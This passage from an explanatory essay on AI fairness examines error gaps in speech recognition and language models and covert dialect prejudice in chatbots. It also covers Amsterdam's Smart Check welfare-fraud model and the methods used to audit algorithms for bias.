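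More accurate systems had smaller gaps in percentage points but similar ratios. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, a gap of 12 points. Apple's had rates of 45% and 23%, a gap of 22 points. Both systems' error rates were roughly twice as high for Black speakers. The ratio was also about two when the researchers compared Black and white people saying identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar couldn't account for the gap. The systems probably had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm.

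Whisper is a good test of what broad data can do, because it was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford and colleagues, 2022) compares it with an earlier model whose labelled training data was 960 hours of audiobooks. Both models had an error rate of 2.7% on clear audiobook recordings, but on a collection of African American speech that Koenecke and colleagues had also used, the earlier model's error rate was 35.6% and Whisper's was 16.2%.

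Whisper reduced errors on African American speech by about 55%, the same as its average reduction across the other collections. If every group's errors fall by 55%, the gap in percentage points also falls by 55%, but the ratio between the groups' error rates stays the same. Broad data helped Black speakers a great deal here, but not visibly more, in proportion, than it helped other speakers.

Later tests also found that gaps remain. In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested four models that learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech. The models made more errors on this dialect than on mainstream American English, and did worst on sentences with the most dialect features. In *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, Graham and Roll (2024) found that Whisper transcribed American and Canadian accents more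 accurately than British and Australian ones, and native speakers more accurately than non-native ones. British speakers aren't a disadvantaged group in most respects, so the gap for British accents probably reflects the supply of recordings more than social prejudice.

General-purpose models can also introduce new kinds of error. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that Whisper invented whole phrases in 1.7% of clips of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% of clips of people without it. About 38% of the invented phrases were harmful, for example because they added violence. The word error rate counts an invented threat the same way as a few misspelt names, so a model could improve on that measure while making more dangerous mistakes.

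Data collected for a group can help that group much more than another large general collection. For the Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge, organisers gave research teams more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people with speech disabilities. Of 22 teams, 12 beat a version of Whisper, and the best reached a word error rate of 8.1%. This strongly supports targeted collection, although 500 people can't represent every kind of impaired speech. Someone whose speech is unlike anyone else's may need a model adjusted to their own voice, much as Treviranus recommends.

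### From a few languages to 1,600

Until recently, speakers of most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages faced a more basic gap: they had no speech recognition in their language at all. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, open models for more than 1,600 languages. Meta said that about 500 of these had never had speech recognition. It trained the models on a very large amount of unlabelled speech and a smaller amount of transcribed speech, and it paid native speakers in many places to make new recordings.

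Meta reports character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words. Its largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had an error rate below 10% for 78% of the languages. That share was 95% among languages with at least ten hours of transcribed training audio and 36% among those with less. Scale has made a speech recognition product possible for hundreds of small languages, but its quality still depends mainly on whether somebody recorded and transcribed the language.

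The 10% threshold is also more lenient than it sounds. If one letter in ten were wrong and the errors were random, about 41% of five-letter words would contain a mistake, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. Real errors tend to cluster, so the figure would usually be lower, but the transcript would still need a lot of correction. It might be good enough for searching an archive like Te Hiku's but too poor for a medical record. A model can be adapted to more languages from a few recorded examples, which could help a community that has its own recordings and wants to use them this way.

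### Judging people by their dialect

Research on text has mainly examined how language models judge people, and larger models have sometimes made things worse. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues distinguished open prejudice, which appears when a prompt names someone's race, from hidden prejudice, which appears when the only clue to race is how the person writes.

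To measure hidden prejudice, they took pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. They asked a model to complete a description of the person who had written each text and recorded the probability it gave to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". For each adjective x they calculated

association = average of log[p(x | African American version) ÷ p(x | standard version)].

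A positive number means the model links the adjective more strongly to the African American English speaker. Newer models gave mostly positive adjectives when the prompts mentioned Black people openly, but when the prompts contained only the dialect, the adjectives were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments since the 1930s.

The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they chose conviction for 68.7% of the African American English texts and 62.1% of the standard ones. In an imaginary murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. No court decides cases this way, so these figures measure a tendency and don't predict harm. But the same tendency could affect people when a firm uses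 a model to assess cover letters or complaints.

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting African American English, which suggests that they understood it better. The larger models also expressed less open prejudice, but their hidden prejudice was stronger. Training on people's ratings of answers reduced open prejudice but had no clear effect on hidden prejudice. Someone who tested the models only by asking them about Black people would have concluded that larger models and further training were solving the problem.

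Later research suggests some reasons. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) examined reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers when training it to produce answers people like. These reward models predicted human preferences less accurately for text in African American English, and often scored such text below the standard version. Training with them could therefore bias a model against the dialect even as it learned to avoid offensive statements. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun et al., 2025) found that models trained to be fair were less likely to register an ambiguous text as being about race. Making race more prominent inside the model reduced its hidden bias, which is a reason to doubt that ignoring race makes a model fairer.

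*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) replicated the American study in German, testing recent models on seven regional dialects. Again, the models associated dialect speakers with negative traits. But they showed more bias when told outright that someone spoke a dialect than when given text in that dialect. Developers may have suppressed open prejudice mainly for groups they had thought about, such as Black Americans, and given little attention to others, such as Bavarians.

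All of these experiments predate the models released in late 2026, which may do better. The hiring tests by Gao and colleagues don't settle the matter, because a name is a fairly obvious sign of race, so the tests come closer to measuring open prejudice.

### Answering questions in less-used languages

Differences between languages are easier to measure, because researchers can translate a test and mark the answers. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) gave 36 models the same difficult questions in 29 languages, and accuracy differed by up to 24.3 percentage points between languages with plenty of text online and those with little.

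OpenAI's published results on a professionally translated set of exam questions allow a comparison over time. GPT-4o, from 2024, answered about 89% correctly in English and 62% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. The company's later reasoning model, o1, answered about 92% and 75%. In terms of errors,

GPT-4o: 11% in English, 38% in Yoruba

o1: 8% in English, 25% in Yoruba.

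The gap fell from 27 points to 17, but Yoruba speakers still got a little over three times as many wrong answers. The smaller gap is a real improvement for them, and it came from a model not built for Yoruba. The steady ratio fits the pattern in speech, where general progress lowered everyone's errors by similar proportions. On an exam with fixed questions, the gap will eventually close as both scores approach 100%, but this may be more because the test has become too easy than because the model serves both groups equally well. Yoruba speakers' own questions, for example about local law or farming, could remain harder for the model than any translated exam.

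### Which gaps close, and how to find out

More data and better models have reduced absolute errors in nearly every area where the task has a right answer, which is a substantial point in favour of starting from large collections and general methods. The ratios between groups' error rates have been slower to improve. They fell sharply in some face software, but the speech and language results suggest that they often stay about the same unless someone collects data for the group that is behind. Hidden prejudice is different because it is not an error that more data can reduce. A model that learns from text in which people look down on a dialect may reproduce that judgement better as it grows.

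Existing comparisons can't say how much of the credit belongs to data, to model size or to deliberate work on fairness, because companies change all of them together. A better experiment would start with one model and train several versions:

1. One gets ten times as much data in the same proportions.
2. Another gets the original data plus a smaller amount from the groups that do worst, at the same total cost.
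3. Another keeps the original data but has ten times as many parameters.
4. The last keeps both data and size and gives more weight to the groups with the highest errors.

Researchers would then test every version on new people in realistic conditions, such as CCTV pictures or phone calls, and publish each group's error rate, along with the difference between groups in percentage points and as a ratio. For face matching, they would have to report these figures at several thresholds, including the one customers use. For language models, they would have to include tests in which only dialect or another indirect clue reveals the group.

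If the first or third version closed the gaps, a company could reasonably rely on general progress. If only the second did, the fault would lie mainly in the data, and if only the fourth did, in the training method. The test would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 1% from one of 2%, which is many more than most researchers recruit. The UK face test, one of the more careful ones, had 60 Black women.

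## Can fairness be added once the question is fixed? Amsterdam's welfare model

Giving more weight to badly served groups changes how a model answers a question, but not the question itself. Amsterdam tried something similar with Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications were worth investigating. The city settled on that question first and then worked hard to make the answers fair. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of AI used by public bodies are scarce. Amsterdam is an exception because it released several versions of its model and ran journalists' tests on data it couldn't legally share.

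### What Amsterdam wanted to avoid

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt, and the government resigned in 2021. Officials had used an algorithm to create risk profiles, but it is unclear how much this contributed. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the algorithm a leading role, but in an earlier account of its methods the newsroom called the extent of that role unclear.

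The earlier account concerns Rotterdam, which used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse compared the scores for two copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic, such as gender. It found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and young people.

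Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed it hadn't used the test. The city said it suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias it couldn't remove. By the city's own evaluation, the model was also only 50% more accurate at finding fraud than choosing people at random, so if random checks found fraud in 10 cases out of 100, the model would find it in about 15.

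### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. The investigator may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation can delay payments. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

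Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the purpose was to prevent debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

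The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was worth investigating. This target is a proxy for the risk of debt and depends partly on an investigator's opinion. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each characteristic affects a person's score. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, and staff checked the application before anyone made a decision.

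The training records were found data and covered only people already selected for investigation. More than half of these records were marked as worth investigating, whereas the existing process flagged only about 7% of all welfare recipients.

### Choosing a fairness measure

Lighthouse Reports compared how the first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
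|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of people with nothing wrong whom the model flagged (wrongful-flag rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes.

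The city decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. This is close to the wrongful-flag rate but not the same, because it counts everyone in the group instead of only the people with nothing wrong:

share of the group wrongly flagged = wrongful-flag rate × share of the group with nothing wrong.

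Dividing the figures in the table shows that 53.0% of the Dutch applicants in these data had nothing wrong, compared with 40.3% of the non-Dutch applicants. This difference affects how large the bias looks. The figure for non-Dutch applicants was 29% higher than for Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but 70% higher by the wrongful-flag rate.

The city's measure does have the practical advantage that an organisation can calculate it by checking only the people the model flagged. To calculate the wrongful-flag rate, the organisation also has to know how many unflagged people had nothing wrong.

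### Reweighting the records

The city then ran the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. Their bias was in the opposite direction, with more wrongful investigations of women and Dutch nationals.

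To correct the model, the city reweighted its training records by nationality. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the records contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them marked as worth investigating, and 100 people with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them marked. A common method sets the weights as follows:

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 50 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.83 |
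| Not worth investigating | 50 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.83 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 |

In training, each group then counts as if 50 of its 100 members were worth investigating. This is a sensible correction if past investigators were too ready to suspect non-Western applicants, but it hides a real difference if the groups did differ. The records can't show which is true, because the only evidence they contain is the investigators' judgements.

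Reweighting worked on the test data, where the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, the public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

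But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse found that the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city told the journalists it hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for each group could hide unequal results for combinations of groups. Suppose four groups of equal size have these shares of people wrongly flagged:

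- Dutch women: 20%
- Dutch men: 10%
- non-Dutch women: 10%
- non-Dutch men: 20%

The average is 15% for Dutch people, non-Dutch people, women and men, so testing nationality and gender separately would show no disparity. A team can also test combinations, but each characteristic added to a combination leaves fewer people in each group to measure.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

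According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the last finding compares the model with caseworkers' earlier performance on different applicants.

The sources also give different dates. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, while the Algorithm Register entry lists April to July and gives September 2023 as the end of the project. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." Lighthouse writes in its summary that the city shelved the project in the fall of 2024, but its own methodology gives November 2023. The statement to the council is the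 best evidence of when the city decided. The 2024 date may refer to a final step or may be a mistake.

The extra investigations are easier to explain than the reversal of the bias. The model had learned from records in which more than half the people were worth investigating, so a threshold score of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

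### Chance, or different applicants?

Whether chance could explain the gap between women and men depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean

men: 96 of 800, or 12.0%

women: 117 of 800, or 14.6%.

A difference that small could easily be luck. Luck would become an unlikely explanation if the model wrongly flagged more than about 18% of the men. At 30%, for example, the numbers would be 240 and 293.

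The earlier success is uncertain too. When the city re-ran its analysis for Lighthouse, it couldn't split the records into the same training and test data as before, and some results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in its bias report. Part of the "return" of bias may therefore be due to imprecision in the two measurements.

Another possibility is that the applicants had changed. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when the share of people with errors changes, but people with errors otherwise look the same in the model's data as before, and so do people without errors. They prove that the wrongful-flag rate stays the same, because it is measured only among people without errors. The share of a group that the model flags can change, as can the share of flags that are wrong and, by the formula above,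 the measure Amsterdam chose.

This makes the city's choice of measure look risky, but it doesn't explain what happened. Suppose reweighting had reduced the share wrongly flagged to 14% for both groups, in data like those in the first table. The wrongful-flag rates would be

non-Dutch: 14% ÷ 40.3% ≈ 35%

Dutch: 14% ÷ 53.0% ≈ 26%.

If 95% of the live applicants in each group had nothing wrong, the model would wrongly flag about 33% of all non-Dutch applicants and 25% of all Dutch ones. Bias would return, but against non-Dutch applicants, whereas in the pilot it went against Dutch ones. This kind of change could explain the pilot result only if the city had balanced its model on quite different data. Otherwise, the link between applicants' characteristics and their errors must have changed, perhaps because the pilot covered a few months of 2023 and the test data came from 2021 and 2022.

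Prejudice among investigators may also have distorted the measurements of bias. Investigators decided whether each flag was wrong. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they would confirm more of the flags against those applicants, and the model would seem to make fewer mistakes about non-Dutch people than it really did. The same prejudice would make caseworkers look biased against Dutch nationals, as they appeared to be in the city's test. Nobody has shown that this happened, but in an unfinished 2024 letter, the city government, Gemeente Amsterdam, acknowledged that studies had found discrimination and racism within its organisation.

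The pilot is therefore weak evidence that reweighting caused a new bias, and better evidence that a correction that works on old records may not last. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating", and the pilot had too few applicants to show that for any system.

### Why the measures conflict

Critics of Smart Check pointed out that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. This roughly fits the city's figures, since a process that flags 7% of people and finds nothing wrong with more than half of them confirms a problem for less than 3.5% of all people checked. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so the share of applications with either fraud or a mistake may have been higher than 3%.

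When fraud is this rare, most flags are wrong even if the model is fairly good. Suppose a model catches 70% of fraud and has a wrongful-flag rate of 20%. Of 1,000 applicants, 30 commit fraud and 970 don't, so the model flags

0.70 × 30 = 21 people who committed fraud

0.20 × 970 = 194 people who didn't.

The model flags 215 people, and 194 of them (90%) are innocent. If the city could cut the share of innocent people who are flagged to 5%, the model would flag about 70 people, roughly as many as caseworkers do, and about 49 of them would be innocent.

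Now suppose there is another group of 1,000 applicants in which 6% commit fraud, and the model works equally well for both groups:

| | 3% commit fraud | 6% commit fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 21 | 42 |
| Wrongly flagged | 194 | 188 |
| Share of the group flagged | 21.5% | 23.0% |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 90% | 82% |

Innocent people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but a flagged person in the second group is more likely to have committed fraud. An investigator who knows this might treat people from that group with more suspicion. To make 90% of flags wrong in both groups while catching the same amount of fraud, the model would have to wrongly flag 388 people in the second group, or 41% of its innocent members. Innocent people in the second group would then be twice as likely to face an investigation as those in the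 first.

In Amsterdam, too, reweighting narrowed the gap in wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, while the gap in the share of each group's flags that were wrong grew substantially. When groups differ in how many people are worth investigating, an imperfect model generally can't achieve equality by all these measures at once, so a team has to decide which remaining inequality is most acceptable. Lighthouse describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong, because a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together.

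That decision can't be made mathematically. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that a method can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether there is a good reason for it. There are also many ways to make two numbers equal. If a model wrongly flags 14% of one group and 18% of another, a developer could equalise the rates by wrongly flagging 18% of both, which would help nobody.

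Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, thought elected politicians should have debated what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. The politicians learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot, after staff had worked on it for years.

### A safeguard that worked

On a favourable reading, the pilot served its purpose, because the city said in advance what the model had to achieve, tried it on a limited number of people and stopped when it fell short. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its model for about four years. Amsterdam put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, though it warned that this was only an estimate.

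Still, the pilot affected real applicants, and the results alone didn't stop it. De Koning and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Groot Wassink later told the council it would have been hard to justify a pilot with "enormous bias" and other parties would have been right to criticise him. Without that political pressure, the project might have continued. In September 2025, nearly two years after the decision, the model's entry in the public Algorithm Register listed it as out of use but still described it as fairer and more effective than the existing process.

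### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, applicants went back to a process that the city's own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the journalists that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

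The city's draft letter lists safeguards for human decisions. A second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. But checking the final decision may not reveal whether the right people were investigated. The city promised a report on human bias in the process, then postponed it several times.

A recent case at UWV, a national benefits agency, shows how serious the problem can be when people make the decisions. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis of 1,682 files from the agency's fraud unit. In the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames were 44% of those in the files but received 74% of the fines. That is about 3.6 times as many fines per person as for people with Dutch surnames. The figures don't account for what each person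 had done, so they can't prove discrimination, but staff also described racist remarks by colleagues. The agency's board had the analysis from December 2025, but nobody carried out the further research recommended in it.

Berkers and Chen are right that a fair comparison has to include the caseworkers. But that doesn't mean the city should have kept the model, which did no better than the caseworkers and led to more people being investigated. The argument better supports testing and correcting the human process as carefully as the model.

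### The people who said no

The city had consulted the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised it on welfare. Staff presented the plan in the autumn of 2021, and two more meetings followed. The council's comments led the city to use fewer characteristics, removing some that could introduce bias, such as age.

In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because so few applications were fraudulent. The city first tested the model for bias two months later, so the council's objection didn't depend on the results. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. But the city could have checked the arithmetic behind their argument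 about the 3%.

This is a clear example of a case where people could influence a model's details but not whether it should exist. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city presents Smart Check as an example of participation and calls the council's input "valuable", without mentioning that the council had asked it to stop. In December 2023, a few weeks after Groot Wassink announced that the pilot would stop, dissolving the council was proposed, and a decision published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) dissolved it. The timing alone doesn't show that the two were connected.

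### A different question

De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. Such a model could also make mistakes, but a wrong prediction might lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit. People who never apply leave few records with the welfare office, so the city would need data from elsewhere and a good reason to use them.

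Since 2022, the Dutch benefits service, Dienst Toeslagen, has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit. The service offers them a personal adviser, which is close to the purpose that Trouw reports for Smart Check. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted the offer, and the algorithm had found most of them.

A system meant to help parents can still put them at risk. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the national audit office criticised the system in 2025, partly because staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. Parents who asked for help could therefore have exposed themselves to investigation. In December 2026 the service was still using the algorithm and hadn't entered it in the public register.

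Other critics would not use prediction at all. Members of the Participation Council wanted the city to address rising living costs and the requirement to document every change in a person's circumstances. IJmker discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally. Weerts suggests that preventing fraud may be a better use of money than keeping an algorithm running, although she thinks governments could use such algorithms properly in some cases. Amnesty International goes further and wants a ban on risk profiling by governments, with public bodies stopping now (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

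### A comparison that could decide

Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and its model on different applicants, with investigators who may have had biases of their own, and it never tested an alternative use of the money. A better trial would work like this:

1. The city chooses its fairness measures, and the largest gap it will accept, before it sees any results.
2. It randomly assigns applications to the model, to caseworkers or to random selection, and investigates the same number from each.
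3. Investigators don't know who or what selected an application and, as far as possible, don't see the applicant's name or nationality.
4. They also check the paperwork of a random sample of people whom nobody flagged, so that the city can calculate wrongful-flag rates and count missed errors.
5. A further group of applicants gets help with filling in the forms, at the same cost. The city later compares debts and unclaimed benefits across all the groups.

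If the model found more errors than the caseworkers did, and with smaller gaps between groups, Berkers and Chen would have a strong case for bringing it back. If neither did better than random selection, the city would have little reason to let either choose whom to investigate. If help with the forms prevented the most debt, the critics would be right that the city had asked the wrong question.

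The trial would have to be much larger than the pilot. The city would need about 2,600 women and 2,600 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongly flagging 12% of one group and 14.6% of the other. At the pilot's rate of applications, reaching those numbers would take 10 to 13 months, so the 12 months de Koning wanted would have been about enough to measure one such gap for the model alone. Comparing the model with caseworkers would take at least twice as long. The Participation Council's objection to experimenting on people who depend on welfare would also apply to this trial, so the city would need to resolve it with the council before the trial began.

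## Do audits and legal duties change products?

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after testing it for bias and having to defend the results to elected politicians. A private company may face no such pressure unless someone audits its product or a law requires it to act.

An audit is a structured test of a product, or of how a team developed it, against stated criteria. The developer's own staff carry out internal audits, and outsiders carry out external ones. Either kind can reveal that a product treats groups differently, but the product improves only if somebody then changes it.

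### Auditing from inside a company

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an internal audit that takes place before a product's launch. They borrowed ideas from aerospace and medical-device companies, which keep detailed records of their design decisions. They illustrated the process with two imaginary products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. The audit has five stages:

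1. In scoping, the auditors read the project proposal, ask whom the product might affect and how badly, and compare it with the company's stated principles. They include independent experts and people from marginalised groups. A faulty photo booth would mostly annoy or exclude customers, while a faulty abuse tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.
2. In mapping, they record who is responsible for each part of the product and interview those people. They also start a list of ways the product could fail, using a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. The booth might fail autistic people who smile differently, or people whose culture expects a serious face in photographs.
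3. In artifact collection, they check that the product team has documented its data and model. If a record is missing, they can make the team write it or write it themselves. The booth's records show that only 22% of the people in its training photographs are over 46.
4. In testing, they try inputs chosen to provoke the failures on their list, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. For the abuse tool, they vary details that are correlated with race or poverty to see whether the predictions change.
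5. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan with the engineers. The company might retrain the booth's model on more varied photographs and let customers choose whether to use the smile trigger. It might pause or cancel the abuse tool.

Scoping is the stage when auditors are most likely to catch a product that addresses the wrong problem. But it begins with a project proposal, so a data-first team will already have chosen a problem to suit its data. The auditors can object, but they are reviewing the team's plan rather than asking what people need.

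The process doesn't specify how small the gap between groups must be. Safety engineers usually decide in advance how much risk they will tolerate, and Raji and colleagues suggest that companies could develop similar limits for fairness. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests, which makes it hard for them to be independent. The auditors give their findings to the company's leaders, who decide whether to launch. A company can therefore follow all five stages and still release a product its auditors would have stopped.

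One document the auditors collect is a model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed these cards in 2019 to do for models what datasheets do for datasets. Developers use a card to describe what a model is for, how they built and tested it, and how well it works for different groups. The photo booth's card includes a warning that someone might misuse the model by treating a smile as a sign of happiness.

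A method-first team could read a model's card before choosing a use for it. The team would still have to trust the developer's own figures, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't test every use other companies will find for it.

### Auditing from outside

External auditors are more independent than internal ones, but they often see only a product's outputs. Researchers can work around this by preparing test cases, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with photographs of members of parliament. Journalists can press public bodies for records, and users can notice failures that nobody thought to test for.

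In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping of photographs seemed to favour white faces. Twitter tested the cropping model and found small differences in favour of white people and women. Its response went beyond the gap between groups to whether cropping needed a model at all. In 2021 it concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, and began showing most photographs uncropped on its phone apps.

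Users can find a fault like this because they see the result, but not when a product hides something from them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), a law article first published in 2019, quotes a lawyer on this problem in job advertisements: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

### What an impact ratio measures

Audits of hiring software often report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is

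20% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.67.

Under a US guideline called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The tool would have to select 24% of women to reach 0.8. The guideline is a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.67 doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and a tool could still discriminate illegally with a ratio of 0.85.

The ratio does not account for chance. If a tool selects three of ten men and two of ten women, selecting one more woman would remove the gap. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the same ratio would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If a tool accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio of 0.92 looks reassuring, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

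An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually have a ratio close to 1. A tool that scores recorded interviews could select equal shares of men and women while rejecting everyone who stammers, and an audit of sex and race would miss this. Even a perfect ratio doesn't establish whether an employer should score people's voices at all.

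### Testing for a gap without knowing who is in which group

To calculate any of these ratios, an auditor needs to know each applicant's group, but many product teams don't have this information.

An audit can ask people which groups they belong to, but they may be afraid to answer. A job applicant with a disability, for example, can't check whether an employer keeps its promise to hide the disability from the people who make the hiring decision. The people who most fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer, so the audit would miss those it most needs to cover.

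Auditors can estimate race instead. US financial regulators have done this with surnames and addresses, using the approximation

chance of a race, given surname and area ∝ (share of people with that surname who are of that race) × (share of that race who live in the area).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. Suppose one in 1,000 Black people and one in 4,000 white people live in a particular area. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the area gives 0.0006 for Black people and 0.0001 for white people. Someone in that area with that surname therefore has about an 86% chance of being Black (0.0006 divided by the total, 0.0007).

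Wrong guesses can hide a gap. Suppose a tool selects 30% of one group and 20% of an equally large one, and the auditor puts a random 20% of each group in the other by mistake. The measured rates will be

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%.

The impact ratio then appears to be 0.79 instead of 0.67. The method is also of little use for characteristics such as disability, which a name and address don't reveal.

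An independent organisation could also hold people's answers and give the company only the results for each group, but people would have to trust that organisation. A company can also test its product without information about real applicants, either by paying volunteers to try it or by using paired applications.

European law is meant to allow such testing without giving companies free use of sensitive data. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use data on characteristics such as ethnicity and health when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this permission to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. The organisation must show that other data, such as anonymised or artificial records, wouldn't be enough, and must restrict access to the sensitive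 data and limit their reuse.

National Law Review reported in January 2026 that the EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the scope narrow. A company that has never recorded its users' ethnicity will still have to ask them about it, estimate it or recruit volunteers.

### What companies did after public criticism

The best-known evidence that publicity changes products is the re-test of face-analysis systems. In it, the three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named all had lower error rates on darker-skinned women than the two they hadn't named.

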